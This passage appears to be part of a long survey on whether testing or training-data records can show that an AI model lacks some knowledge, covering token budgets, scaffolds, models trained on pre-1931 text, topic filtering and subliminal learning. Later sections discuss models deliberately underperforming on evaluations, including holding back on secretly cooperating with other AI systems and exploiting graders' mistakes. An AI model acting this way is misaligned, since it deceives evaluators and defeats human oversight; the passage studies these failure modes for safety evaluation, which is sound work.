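The multi-hop tests required models to combine a few stored facts in little or no time. People who use AI systems for real work often give them hours, millions of tokens, a search engine and software that organises the job. With these resources, a model may reach K without having stored it, by reasoning at length from what it knows, learning K from material in the prompt, or looking K up.

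Suppose the invented engineering system has not stored K, the fact that people reach a stop button fastest when it is at waist height. An engineer asks where to put a button, and the system works out K by reasoning through everything it has stored about fifty presses and their safety drills. Claim 5, that the model cannot work K out from what it has or can look up, is therefore false. Claims 1 to 3 are also false, because the engineer only had to ask an ordinary question and wait for the answer.

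If the system reaches K only when the engineer pastes in the drill records, claim 1 still holds, since the model can't state K when someone simply asks. Claims 2 and 5 fail if the records don't state the conclusion outright. If a search tool finds K in an ergonomics handbook, claim 5 also fails, but claims 1 to 3 may still hold for the model without the tool. Claim 4, that the parameters do not encode K, holds in all of these cases.

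### Seven benchmarks with much larger budgets

Inference-time compute is the computation a model spends while answering, usually measured in tokens. Most published tests set a fairly low limit on it. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at UK AISI (2026) measured the effect of raising this limit. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks and added earlier AISI results on two hacking benchmarks, for a total of 12 models.

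On the five main benchmarks, each attempt could use between 5 and 30 million tokens, 10 to 625 times the smallest budget in common use. When an attempt's text grew too long for the model to handle, the software replaced the older part with the model's own summary of it. The model could submit up to 999 answers. In half of the attempts it received only confirmation that its answer had been saved, and in the other half it was told whether the answer was right. An attempt succeeded if any answer was right, and it ended early if three answers in a row meant the same thing.

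The table shows the average gain from raising the budget. Where the usual budget is a range, the gain is measured from the top of that range. The last column shows the gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Budget tested | Gain, in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
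| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a command line) | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench's gain looks very small, but its budget rose by only about a third. Relative to that increase, it gained more than Humanity's Last Exam did. The two largest gains are uncertain because each varied between models by nearly as much as the gain itself, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems.

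### Rising curves and flat ones

McFadyen and colleagues plotted the success rate against the number of tokens used and checked whether each curve was still rising at the end. If y(B) is the success rate at the full budget B, the final slope is

g = [y(B) − y(B/2)] / log₁₀ 2

They treated a curve as flat if g was below one percentage point per tenfold increase. By this standard, curves were still rising when the tokens ran out for all six models on TerminalBench, all ten models on a set of 71 hacking challenges, and three of the five models on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step network attack. Results on FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro were mixed. On HealthBench, every curve was flat within the usual 16,000 tokens.

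If a model's success rate is still rising with its token budget, some of its failures would have been successes with a larger budget. A tester can then report only that the model did not do the task within, say, 10 million tokens. The probability of detecting an ability also depends on the budget. Suppose that models known to have an ability show it in 30% of attempts at 1 million tokens and 60% at 10 million. If a new model is initially given even odds of having the ability, a failure at 1 million tokens lowers that probability to 41%, while a failure at 10 million lowers it to 29%.

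A flat curve is better evidence, but a restriction claim needs a stricter standard than flatness. With 100 tasks and five attempts at each, a curve counts as flat even if one of the 500 attempts succeeds for the first time during the last doubling of the budget. That success barely changes the average score, but it refutes the developer's claim if the claim was that the model couldn't do that task.

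The test's rules can also flatten a curve. On HealthBench, every attempt without feedback ended because the model kept repeating its answer, before it ran out of tokens. The results are therefore very weak evidence of what a model could do with 10 million tokens of work on a medical question. Dividing the same budget among ten separate attempts raised the share of HealthBench tasks with at least one above-median answer from 50% to 78%, and the share of Humanity's Last Exam questions answered correctly from 42% to 61%. Time limits, caps on the number of turns and bad summaries of earlier work can produce a false plateau in much the same way.

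On FrontierMath, ten short attempts added only about three points over one long attempt, and the three newest models tested did worse with the short attempts. Testers who want to rule out a capability need to try both.

Feedback matters most where a model can use it to keep searching. On Humanity's Last Exam, allowing resubmission added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and 9 points when it wasn't. On SWE-Bench Pro the figures were 16 and 13, and on the other three benchmarks feedback made no significant difference to success. Applying this to facts requires some caution, because each "wrong" rules out a possibility and makes a lucky guess more likely. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. They consider feedback most realistic where users have an independent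 check, such as running a program or verifying a proof.

### Why last year's budget is too small

A token budget that was large enough for one model may be too small for its successor. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two of five attempts. On all six benchmarks compared this way, newer models had more tasks within reach, and on five they also solved those tasks more reliably. The newer models didn't consistently need fewer tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones mostly kept improving as the budget grew.

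So a developer who tests each new model with the same token budget can underestimate the newest ones most. A result of "no change since the last version" may mean that both models ran out of tokens, when only the newer one would have scored higher with more.

### The software around the model

Scaffolding can change the result for the same model and questions. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants whose questions require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Each model tried every question three times with each of three scaffolds. The first had the model alternate between thinking and acting, the second divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater that reviewed progress, and the third had the model write a complete plan before using any tools.

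Excluding runs affected by a software fault, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 percentage points higher on the harder questions with the best scaffold than with the worst. Counting those runs as wrong answers reduces the gap to 14 points, because the fault mostly affected the scaffolds that worked best. Opus also benefited more from the structured scaffolds on the harder questions than the two smaller Claude models did, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds.

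Part of the 28 points may be due to tools. The alternating scaffold, which did worst with Opus, had a web browser, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor. Claude Haiku 4.5's results on the easier questions are better evidence that the scaffold itself matters. The scaffold that planned first got clearly different results from the one with a planner, actor and rater, even though both had the same tools. The gaps of four to six points for GPT-5.5 could be noise, since the best of three scores is always at least as high as the worst. Starace also ran every model with reasoning turned off. Models that reason might do some of the planning themselves and depend less on the scaffold.

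*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) gives a mathematical reason why such simple software helps. For example, suppose a map shows places joined by one-way roads, and the model can only answer whether a road leads directly from one place to another. To find out whether a route exists between a start and a destination, a short program keeps a list of the places it has reached, uses the model to find the roads leading out of each, and adds any new places to the list. It stops when it reaches the destination or has nowhere left to try. The program always gets the right answer, although each call to the model is a trivial lookup.

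Even a model that is given the whole map may fail when asked for the answer directly. Gai and colleagues consider models with a fixed number of layers whose written reasoning grows only with the logarithm of the map's size, so doubling the map allows only a few more tokens. Earlier work showed that circuits of fixed depth, which form a class called TC⁰, can do anything such a model can do. Finding routes on one-way maps is among the hardest problems in another class, NL, which contains the problems that a certain idealised computer can solve with very little memory. Most complexity theorists believe that some problems in NL are outside TC⁰. If they are right, no model of this kind can answer correctly for every map.

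The proof covers the worst case as maps grow ever larger, so we can't use it to predict where a particular model will fail. It also doesn't apply when the reasoning is long enough. But the same gap appeared in an experiment on competition mathematics. A model with 1.7 billion parameters solved 43.6% of the problems inside a scaffold that called it 85 times to propose and combine solutions. Gai and colleagues then trained the same model on transcripts of that process to do the same work in one pass, but its accuracy stalled near 36%. A model with 4 billion parameters closed the gap.

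This experiment suggests that testers who fine-tune a model still need scaffolding, even though fine-tuning was the most effective way to recover abilities that researchers had hidden behind passwords. A restriction claim can hold after fine-tuning and still prove false when someone runs the model without fine-tuning inside a loop. For the engineering system, the places on the map could be conclusions and the roads single steps of inference. A system that can judge only one step at a time could then reach any conclusion that a chain of those steps leads to, if the program has time to search.

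### What models trained on old text have derived

When an ordinary model answers correctly after long reasoning, it is hard to tell whether it derived the answer or remembered it. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model only on text from before a certain date and asking it about a later discovery.

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, did this with talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931, apart from some later material included by mistake. Python dates from the 1990s, so no text from before 1931 contains a Python program. The researchers put several Python functions in the prompt as examples and asked for new ones that solved problems from a standard programming test. They gave talkie and a series of other models trained on old text 100 chances at each problem.

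The models solved some problems, and the larger models did slightly better, but they were far behind models of the same design trained on the modern web. Every correct solution was either a single line or a small change to one of the examples. For the best solution, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and the task was to write the decoder. Talkie copied the encoder and changed a plus sign to a minus.

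This may suggest an understanding of inverse functions, as Levine and colleagues think, but the model could also have been lucky. A model that copies an example and alters one character has few sensible characters to alter, and this one had 100 tries. Counting how many of the 100 were right would help separate understanding from luck. Either way, the prompt supplied nearly all of the answer, so the result is weak evidence that a model can learn a skill from a few examples.

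Attempts to have models rediscover physics have produced even less. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, describes a model called Machina Mirabilis, which the independent researcher Michael Hla trained on text from before 1900. Hla hoped that it would arrive at quantum mechanics and relativity, and gave it observations that physicists of the time could have made, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. Hla also gave it the thought experiment about a person in a lift that led Einstein towards general relativity.

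The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but it didn't develop the idea. It mostly failed, imitating the phrasing of old physics without connecting the phenomena. Even the near miss depended a good deal on the tester, Hla, who knew, as a physicist in 1899 would not have, which observations mattered and which of the model's many answers to notice.

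张 also describes an experiment in which Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, and colleagues trained a model on simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. They hoped the model would find that law, but it came up with a different, incorrect law for each system.

In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that such failures are to be expected. On this view, a language model can find patterns in data and could plausibly deduce the theorems of general relativity from Einstein's assumptions. But it can't invent those assumptions, because Einstein had too little data to find them as a pattern and no earlier premises to deduce them from.

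If Zahavy is right, some discoveries are out of reach for language models, but that does little to support a restriction claim, because deduction alone can take a model a very long way. In May 2026, AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Mullainathan called this real conceptual progress, but noted that the AI built on ideas already in the literature. *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery* (Humphries, 2026) recounts that by late November AI had also solved the Navier–Stokes problem and proved the Riemann hypothesis. No training text contained those proofs. A developer who had certified in 2025 that a model's training data held no proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have been right, but the certification would not have shown whether a model could produce one.

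The failures of the old-text models are thus null results from small models, and they set no limit on what larger ones could derive. Mathematics has an advantage over other subjects because a model can check a proof without observing the world. But a model cannot deduce from the axioms of arithmetic how many digits an adult can remember. To derive that, the engineering system needs records of what people did, such as the keypad logs.

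### Whether looking something up counts

Suppose that the engineering system has stored nothing about human memory and couldn't derive anything about it, but has a search engine. One can reasonably say that it still lacks the knowledge. If a system knew everything it could look up, any system with web access would know nearly everything ever published, and restriction claims about such systems would all be trivially false. A developer can also disconnect a search tool in a moment, but can't remove a fact stored in the parameters so easily.

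The opposing argument, that information a model can look up should count as its knowledge, starts from the purpose of claiming that the model lacks it. The independent audit that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted fails if the transit planner can read about how its reviewers judge designs, wherever that information was stored. Looking things up also takes ability. The system has to choose what to search for, recognise the right page and combine several sources, and the GAIA results show that success at this varies greatly with the scaffold.

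Neither answer is right for every claim. The choice depends on facts about the system that people will actually run:

- What it can reach. If the engineering system runs on an isolated computer with a fixed set of manuals, the web is irrelevant. If a customer connects it to the company's accident reports, those reports count.
- Who controls its access. A developer who hosts a model can withhold a search tool and keep a record of every query. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can attach whatever tools they like, so a claim about its misuse has to assume that they will.
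- What its users could find without it. A dangerous fact on the first page of any search engine's results gives a misuser little extra help. A procedure scattered over fifty technical papers is different, because the system may do work that the user couldn't. For the transit planner, public availability makes no difference.
- Whether it keeps what it finds. Some scaffolds let a system save notes for later tasks. Switching off the search tool after the system has read the ergonomics handbook doesn't remove the notes.
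- How much computation its users can afford. If customers can run the system for 50 million tokens on one problem, a test that stopped at one million covers only a small part of what they could do with it.

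## Checking the training data instead of the model

A developer can try to show that K was never in the training data instead of testing the finished model. The argument is that a model's parameters start out as random numbers, so anything they encode about the world must have come from training. If K wasn't in the training data, the model can't recall it, however it is prompted.

Mutual information makes this exact. Let Y be the answer to a question, D everything the developer used in training, and θ the resulting parameters. Y can affect the parameters only through D, so

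I(θ; Y) ≤ I(D; Y)

The parameters θ can't carry more information about the answer than the training data D did. If D carries none, neither does θ, and no prompt, probe or fine-tuning on other facts can get the answer out of it. Unlike a list of failed questions, this argument covers every question that could be put to the model, including those nobody thought to ask.

The evidence for a clean corpus is provenance, the record of what data went into a model and where it came from. But the claim that a corpus doesn't contain K is also a claim of absence, and it usually rests on a search that found nothing. If auditors read 3,000 random documents and find no forbidden material, then by the rule of three, up to 0.1% of the corpus could still contain some, which is 300,000 documents in a corpus of 300 million. Auditors can at least read whole documents, while people who test models see only what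 the model produces.

### Leaks in a model from 1930

Models trained only on old text are a good test of this approach because a date defines the forbidden domain. The Second World War clearly falls after a 1930 cutoff, whereas people can disagree about whether a document counts as psychology.

Talkie, the 13-billion-parameter model that had to write Python with none in its training data, was trained on 260 billion tokens, which would take one person reading day and night about 1,500 years to check. Levine and colleagues collected books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions from before 1931, then built a classifier to remove anachronistic documents. The classifier used n-grams, short runs of consecutive words, to classify each document as a whole.

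Some later material got into the training data. When someone asked an earlier 7-billion-parameter version who was president in 1936 and what laws he had signed, it named Franklin D. Roosevelt and three New Deal laws, though it dated two of the laws to 1935 instead of 1933. Roosevelt was governor of New York in 1930, so his name could have been a good guess, but the titles of the laws could not. The 13-billion-parameter version still has knowledge of some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

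Levine and colleagues describe two ways for such material to get in. A modern document may have the wrong date in its catalogue entry, or an old book may come with a later introduction or footnotes. A filter that classifies whole documents will probably have trouble detecting the second, because one modern footnote hardly changes the wording of a 400-page book. They also found that the newest software for transcribing scanned pages tends to insert modern facts, so even the transcript of a correctly dated page from 1890 can contain them.

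Modern influence also entered after pre-training. To make talkie into a chatbot, the researchers first fine-tuned it on questions and answers drawn from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then trained it to produce replies that Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated highly, and fine-tuned it again on conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. After this process, the 7-billion-parameter version answered in listicles. D has to include every stage of training, because even a perfect catalogue of pre-1931 books would not have revealed any of this influence.

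### Surprise and recall in a model from 1913

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) took more precautions in *A Language Model from 1913*. Their model, TypewriterLM, has about 7 billion parameters and learned from 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. They removed library stamps, web addresses and editors' credits from the text. When they trained the model to follow instructions, they accepted only answers that used words from a historical source passage and common words such as "the".

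They then tested it on 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025, taken from Wikipedia's timelines. Their first measure was how much a description of each event surprised the model:

surprise = −log₂ P(description and year) / (length in bytes)

TypewriterLM averaged 1.24 bits per byte on events up to its cutoff and 1.60 on later events. Bits per byte for Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model, stayed comparatively flat across the centuries.

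The jump suggests that the cutoff is real, but Luo and colleagues judged that it couldn't rule out leaks. Average surprise can hide a few exceptions. If TypewriterLM had learned 1% of the later events well enough to lower their surprise to the level of the earlier ones, the average would have fallen by only 0.004 bits.

So they also tested recall. They kept the 1,744 events that a modern Gemini model could describe and date, and asked each old-text model what the event was and when it happened. Strict marking required the right year and some correct information that wasn't in the question. Relaxed marking required only the information. The table gives results for the chat version of each model that recalled the most earlier events under strict marking:

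| Model | Cutoff | Earlier events recalled (strict) | Later events recalled (strict) | Later events recalled (relaxed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 1930 | 34.5% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 6.2% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

TimeCapsuleLLM showed no leaked knowledge of later events, but it also failed every question about events it was supposed to know. Luo and colleagues point out that failing to recall later events is meaningful only if a model can recall earlier ones. They also mention that a model from the same project produces the phrase "Digitized by Google".

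TypewriterLM's 0.1% is a single event out of 1,168. The model recalled only about 6% of earlier events, so if its corpus covered 16 later events equally well, the test would still find only one of them on average. Talkie is a clearer warning, because it scored zero after its developers had already found leaks by talking to it. If its corpus covered seven later events as thoroughly as the earlier ones, talkie would still have a 5% chance of recalling none. Leaked events probably appear in fewer documents than earlier events do, which makes them harder to detect. Strict marking also rejects a leaked fact if the model gets the year wrong, as talkie's predecessor did with two of the New Deal laws. In an earlier run of the test, talkie itself had correctly dated the New Deal to 1933.

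### No correct predictions in 149 trials

Economists have reason to want models with a strict cutoff, because a model can't fairly "predict" share prices in 2010 if it has read the news from 2011. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) introduced ChronoGPT-Instruct, a series with one model for every cutoff year from 1999 to 2024. To look for leaks of later information, the researchers gave each model 12 unfinished texts, six about US presidents and six about major events, and recorded the likeliest continuation. One text, for example, stopped just before the name of the virus behind the health crisis of 2003.

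The models were right in 143 of 163 trials where the answer fell within the model's permitted period. They were wrong in all 149 trials where it fell after the cutoff, 73 on presidents and 76 on events. He and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence of leakage.

The 149 failures come from 11 prompts repeated on 25 closely related models, so they are not independent. Counting each prompt once gives an upper bound of 24% on the success rate for such prompts. Treating all 149 failures as independent would wrongly lower that bound to below 2%.

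The result is still useful because the prompts ask about very famous facts, which the models usually recalled when the facts predated their cutoffs. If the developers had filed a large quantity of later news under earlier dates, the prompts would probably have revealed it. They probably wouldn't reveal a few stray documents, and even a great deal of text on a fact doesn't guarantee that a model will recall it. All ten models with cutoffs from 2015 to 2024 gave George W. Bush as the president who took office in 2009, although their training period covered most or all of Barack Obama's presidency, so that prompt alone would not have distinguished them from models with a 2007 cutoff.

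He and colleagues also argue mathematically that their models have no leakage, but the argument assumes that every document has the right date, and they acknowledge that scanning errors can produce wrong ones. They used GPT-4.1 to screen the fine-tuning examples for later knowledge, and they accept that it may have misclassified some.

### Filtering a subject out of web text

Most restriction claims are about a subject, which is harder to filter by than a date. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of models trained on ordinary web text. They used fairly harmless facts about virology and laboratory methods as a stand-in for that knowledge.

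The researchers had a language model list the key terms in about 24,000 documents on the subject, and a program flagged every training document that contained at least two of those terms. The stronger of two filters removed every flagged document, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in the final phase. The weaker filter used a classifier to keep some of the flagged documents in the final phase, so it removed only 4.96% of the documents in that phase.

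They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. On a test that scored each possible answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on 305 million tokens of text about the removed subject, in 10,000 steps. The filtered models were substantially resistant to this, withstanding more than ten times as much retraining as models protected by the best existing methods.

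Deeb and Roger trained a model on some facts and asked about others, but this retraining used text about the forbidden subject itself. Even a completely ignorant model should therefore eventually improve, though slowly, because it has to learn the subject from the beginning. A second experiment is easier to interpret because the researchers fine-tuned the models on unrelated Wikipedia text, which couldn't have taught them much about the subject. Models whose knowledge had only been scrambled after training quickly recovered it, while the filtered models didn't improve.

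O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 10,000 training steps a large number, because anyone who can run a hundred can run thousands more for little extra money. They think good training text would be harder to obtain.

They also wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and put the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well with the answers supplied this way. A good search engine could also supply the answers, so claim 5 fails for a filtered model that has access to one.

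### Material that filters don't recognise

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxic language. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise judges filtering more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

Knowledge of people is a broad domain, and it isn't confined to a small share of documents, because anything written for a reader contains some evidence of what its author expected readers to want, notice or misunderstand. In the case of the invented engineering system, a filter based on a list of psychological terms would catch a paper on working memory but miss the keypad specifications. A filter strict enough to catch the specifications might have to remove most of the manuals too.

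One partial remedy is to remove passages instead of whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens to suppress medical knowledge. This harmed other abilities less than document filtering that achieved the same suppression. They report that their largest filtered models needed about 7,000 times as much computation as unfiltered ones to reach a given level on medical text, but these models were still learning something from the data that remained.

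Filtering is also weak when the forbidden skill is close to one the developer wants to keep. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training text and reinforcement learning environments. *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, reports that the model's score on a test of finding and exploiting software flaws fell only from 90.5% to 81%, and that it still beat its predecessor. Moonshot had kept the model's general programming ability, which is much of what a hacker needs.

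The corpus can also carry information about K without stating it anywhere. The two files on stop buttons and safety drills together carry information about which height is best, so I(D; Y) isn't zero. The argument requires it to be zero, which is a stricter condition than the model never having seen K.

### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which reading every training document would not have revealed what the model learned. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats. They have it continue lists of three-digit numbers and discard any output that contains anything else. They then fine-tune a second copy of the same base model, the student, on the lists. The student sometimes starts naming cats as its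 favourite animal.

Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the student starting from the same parameters as its teacher. Learning to imitate the teacher's output then moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's, whatever the output is about. Their experiments found no transfer between models that started from different parameters.

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) transferred something closer to knowledge than a liking for cats. They trained a teacher model on 50,000 examples to predict the outputs of a small neural network with random parameters, which no existing text could have described. They then trained a student model on the teacher's word lists and its answers to unrelated instructions, after removing all digits and any words from the task. The student's predictions accounted for 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, compared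 with 92% for the teacher and 27% for the best simple linear formula.

This worked only when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for up to 32 possible tokens at each step. A student trained on just the finished text learned the right answer format but nothing about the network. Ordinary text was enough to pass on a skill the student already had in a weak form. After the student was trained on a letter-counting teacher's answers to unrelated requests, its accuracy at counting letters rose from 27% to 60%.

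Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it usually vanished when they changed the student's standing instructions, and disappeared when they trained all of the parameters instead of a small add-on. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports transfer when training all the parameters of a small model, and much weaker transfer between models with different origins. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students ended up liking the teacher's animal more than any student in the control group did, typically by 35 percentage points over their controls. When the two models had different starting parameters and a different order of training data, 19% did, typically by less than one point. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between two larger models from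 different families.

None of these experiments passed on a specific fact, such as the name of a reagent, so it would be a mistake to treat every list of numbers as a possible leak. The inequality also still holds, because the lists carry information about the teacher even though people can't see it. But a provenance record now has to state which documents a model wrote and what that model had learned, especially if it is closely related to the model being trained. GPT-3 generated about 67,000 of the fine-tuning examples for ChronoGPT-Instruct, and it was trained on plenty of text from after 1999. The two models have different origins, so the risk is probably small, but checking the examples for modern facts can't show that it is zero.

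### Records that outsiders can't check

A developer with good records of its training data can make a strong case to itself that its model lacks certain knowledge, but outsiders often have to take its word. O'Brien and colleagues note that several leading developers publicly say they filter harmful material from their training data, but none has said precisely what they removed, how much, or how well it worked. Talkie's developers published its parameters but not its corpus. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, quotes Levine as promising to do their best to share the data, or at least scripts to reproduce it.

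Publishing a full list of what a filter removed could show someone planning misuse what to read. A published corpus is good evidence about what a model knows only if the developer trained the model on that corpus and nothing else, and an outsider could confirm this directly only by repeating the training.

### Starting from the record and testing for leaks

In Bayes' rule, the training data's provenance sets the starting probability that a model has K, and the tests raise or lower it. With the earlier figures of a 30% chance of success per attempt and a 20% chance of a blind spot, ten failures lower the probability only from 99% to 96% for a well-known fact and a model trained on the open web. If good records justify starting at 5%, the same ten failures lower it to 1.2%.

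A developer can roughly estimate the starting probability by mixing marked forbidden documents into the corpus before filtering and counting how many survive. If the filter catches 99% of them and its misses are independent, a fact that appeared in five documents has a 5% chance of surviving in at least one, and a fact that appeared in a hundred has a 63% chance. Filtering is therefore more convincing for obscure facts than for common knowledge. Misses are unlikely to be fully independent, since a filter that fails on one scanned table will tend to fail on others like it.

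The combination has a weakness, because good filtering also makes the tests less sensitive. Any K that survives will be in a handful of documents, perhaps in odd wording, and the model will seldom produce it. If its chance of producing K is 3% per attempt instead of 30%, ten failures lower the probability that it knows K only from 5% to 4%, and nearly all of the confidence that K is absent comes from the records. A matching model trained on the unfiltered data, like the one O'Brien and colleagues used for comparison, can show that the questions work when the knowledge is there, but not how often they would detect the little that survives filtering.

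Testers can compensate by targeting the places where the filter most likely failed, such as footnotes, badly scanned pages and documents that barely passed. One success can then refute the claim and expose a fault in the records. TypewriterLM, which should have known nothing about events after 1913, could state that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, and an earlier version could describe the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced the first answer to a series on American mineral resources that began in 1882, and the second to the journal of the House of Representatives, which began in 1789. Their main source dated every volume in such a series by the first one, so the later volumes passed the filter. They have yet to trace a third leak, the founding of the International Labour Organization in 1919, so they can't say whether correcting those dates would remove it.

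## Testing systems more capable than their testers

Anyone who checks training documents or a model's answers for K has to be able to recognise K. This is easy if K is the name of a reagent, but much harder if the system can do things its testers can't, because they may not know what to ask for or what a good answer looks like. The invented engineering system, for example, might come to understand operators better than any psychologist, and use that understanding in designs that psychologists would mark as mistakes.

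People who study evaluations disagree about whether any finite amount of testing could support a restriction claim about such a system.

### No way to tell when elicitation is complete

Barnett and Thiergart think that failed elicitation can't establish that a model lacks knowledge, at least while evaluators measure capabilities by observing behaviour. Their main reason is that evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have got the most out of a model. More training, a better scaffold or a new way of interacting with the model might succeed where earlier attempts failed.

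On a cybersecurity benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. When researchers at Project Naptime put the same model in a different scaffold, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. No one could have told from the first result that the model could score 14 times as high. A model can also learn missing parts of a skill from its prompt while it works, so a model that narrowly fails at every component of a dangerous task might still complete the whole task.

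Barnett and Thiergart allow a partial exception for misuse. Evaluators who want to rule out misuse only have to find more than an attacker would, not everything a model can do, and they may have an advantage, such as access to a version of the model without safety training. This advantage disappears if someone steals or publishes the parameters, and evaluators might never match the resources of a hostile state.

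That exception doesn't apply to a system that pursues harmful aims of its own. Such a system could use abilities that no evaluator has elicited, so evaluators would have to be at least as good at eliciting its abilities as the system is at using them. Fine-tuning needs examples, and nobody can write examples of a type of security flaw that only the system has discovered. Evaluators may not even think of the right test. For example, Barnett and Thiergart suggest that a language model also trained on genomes might spot biological threats that people have missed.

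Failed elicitation can be strong evidence that a model lacks knowledge when testers have a well-founded estimate of how likely they were to detect that knowledge if it existed, so the claim that it cannot establish this is too broad for all models. The claim is much stronger for systems that outperform their testers. Researchers usually estimate the chance of detection by planting an ability in a model and looking for it, and they can only plant abilities that some person or model has already demonstrated.

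### A stand-in for the worst case

In Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, Clymer argues that testing can set an upper limit on how dangerously a model will perform in a particular setting if certain claims hold, and that whether they hold is a messy empirical question. Such a limit is weaker than a restriction claim. For example, we could infer little about what a model has stored from a limit on how many security holes it inserts into a company's code each month.

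The developer replaces whoever it is worried about with a stand-in at least as dangerous. For human attackers, the stand-in is a red team, a group paid to attack the system. A red team of 100 full-time contractors is probably larger and more skilled than all the lone terrorists who might try to misuse the model. It can't match the whole research community, whose methods keep improving, so the developer has to repeat the test as new methods appear. Retesting works only while the developer controls the model, since nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

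The model itself may also perform better in use than in testing. Here the stand-in is a copy that the developer trains to do the dangerous task as well as it can. The copy's score is a trustworthy limit only if three things are true:

1. If the model would underperform on the test tasks, it would also do so on the training tasks.
2. The training penalises underperformance, so that worse work gets a worse score.
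3. Training removes the underperformance it penalises, on the test tasks as well.

The first claim can fail by bad luck. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains the model on five chosen at random and tests it on the other five. If the model holds back only on secretly cooperating with other AI systems, that task has an even chance of being in the test half, in which case the model is not trained on it.

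The third claim can fail even if the training penalises everything it should. Good demonstrations are expensive, so there may be too few of them. A model might also hold back so rarely that its average score barely drops. Clymer also describes an ability that training may not reach. A model with a long-lasting memory might learn from shorter tasks how to keep learning on the job for a month, while its developers have no workable way to train it over such a long period. Outside these cases, Clymer expects a simple habit of holding back to disappear after a few examples, as it mostly did in the experiments with password-locked models.

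The second claim fails when people can neither demonstrate the best performance nor grade it. A model that learns to imitate human demonstrations will do the task about as well as a human, even if it could do better. If graders can't tell its best work from its second best, training won't penalise it for holding back and may teach it to exploit the graders' mistakes. The third claim then gives no protection, because training removes only behaviour that it penalises.

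Testers can miss what a model knows even if it isn't better than people at everything. It might recognise who runs an anonymous account from the style of the posts, when a tester in a hurry would not. The methods that work best for a model may also differ from those that work best for people. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did, so training them to work like the experts could make them worse.

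Graders do have one advantage in time. Clymer points out that a person can spend a week judging what a model produced in five minutes. Some tasks don't need a human judge. A computer can check a formal proof, and a chess game ends in a win, a draw or a loss. Testers could likewise build the engineering system's control panels and count how often operators press the wrong button. They would learn whether a layout works even if no psychologist could explain why.

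### Right answers marked wrong

Physicists have already had trouble grading a model. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical calculation would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, with web search and other tools, got 49 right at an average cost of under $3 per calculation.

Astra's score was lower at first because the researchers recorded an error on several problems where its answer differed from the specialist's. When they reviewed these problems more closely and consulted the specialists, they found that Astra had been right every time and the original solutions contained subtle mistakes.

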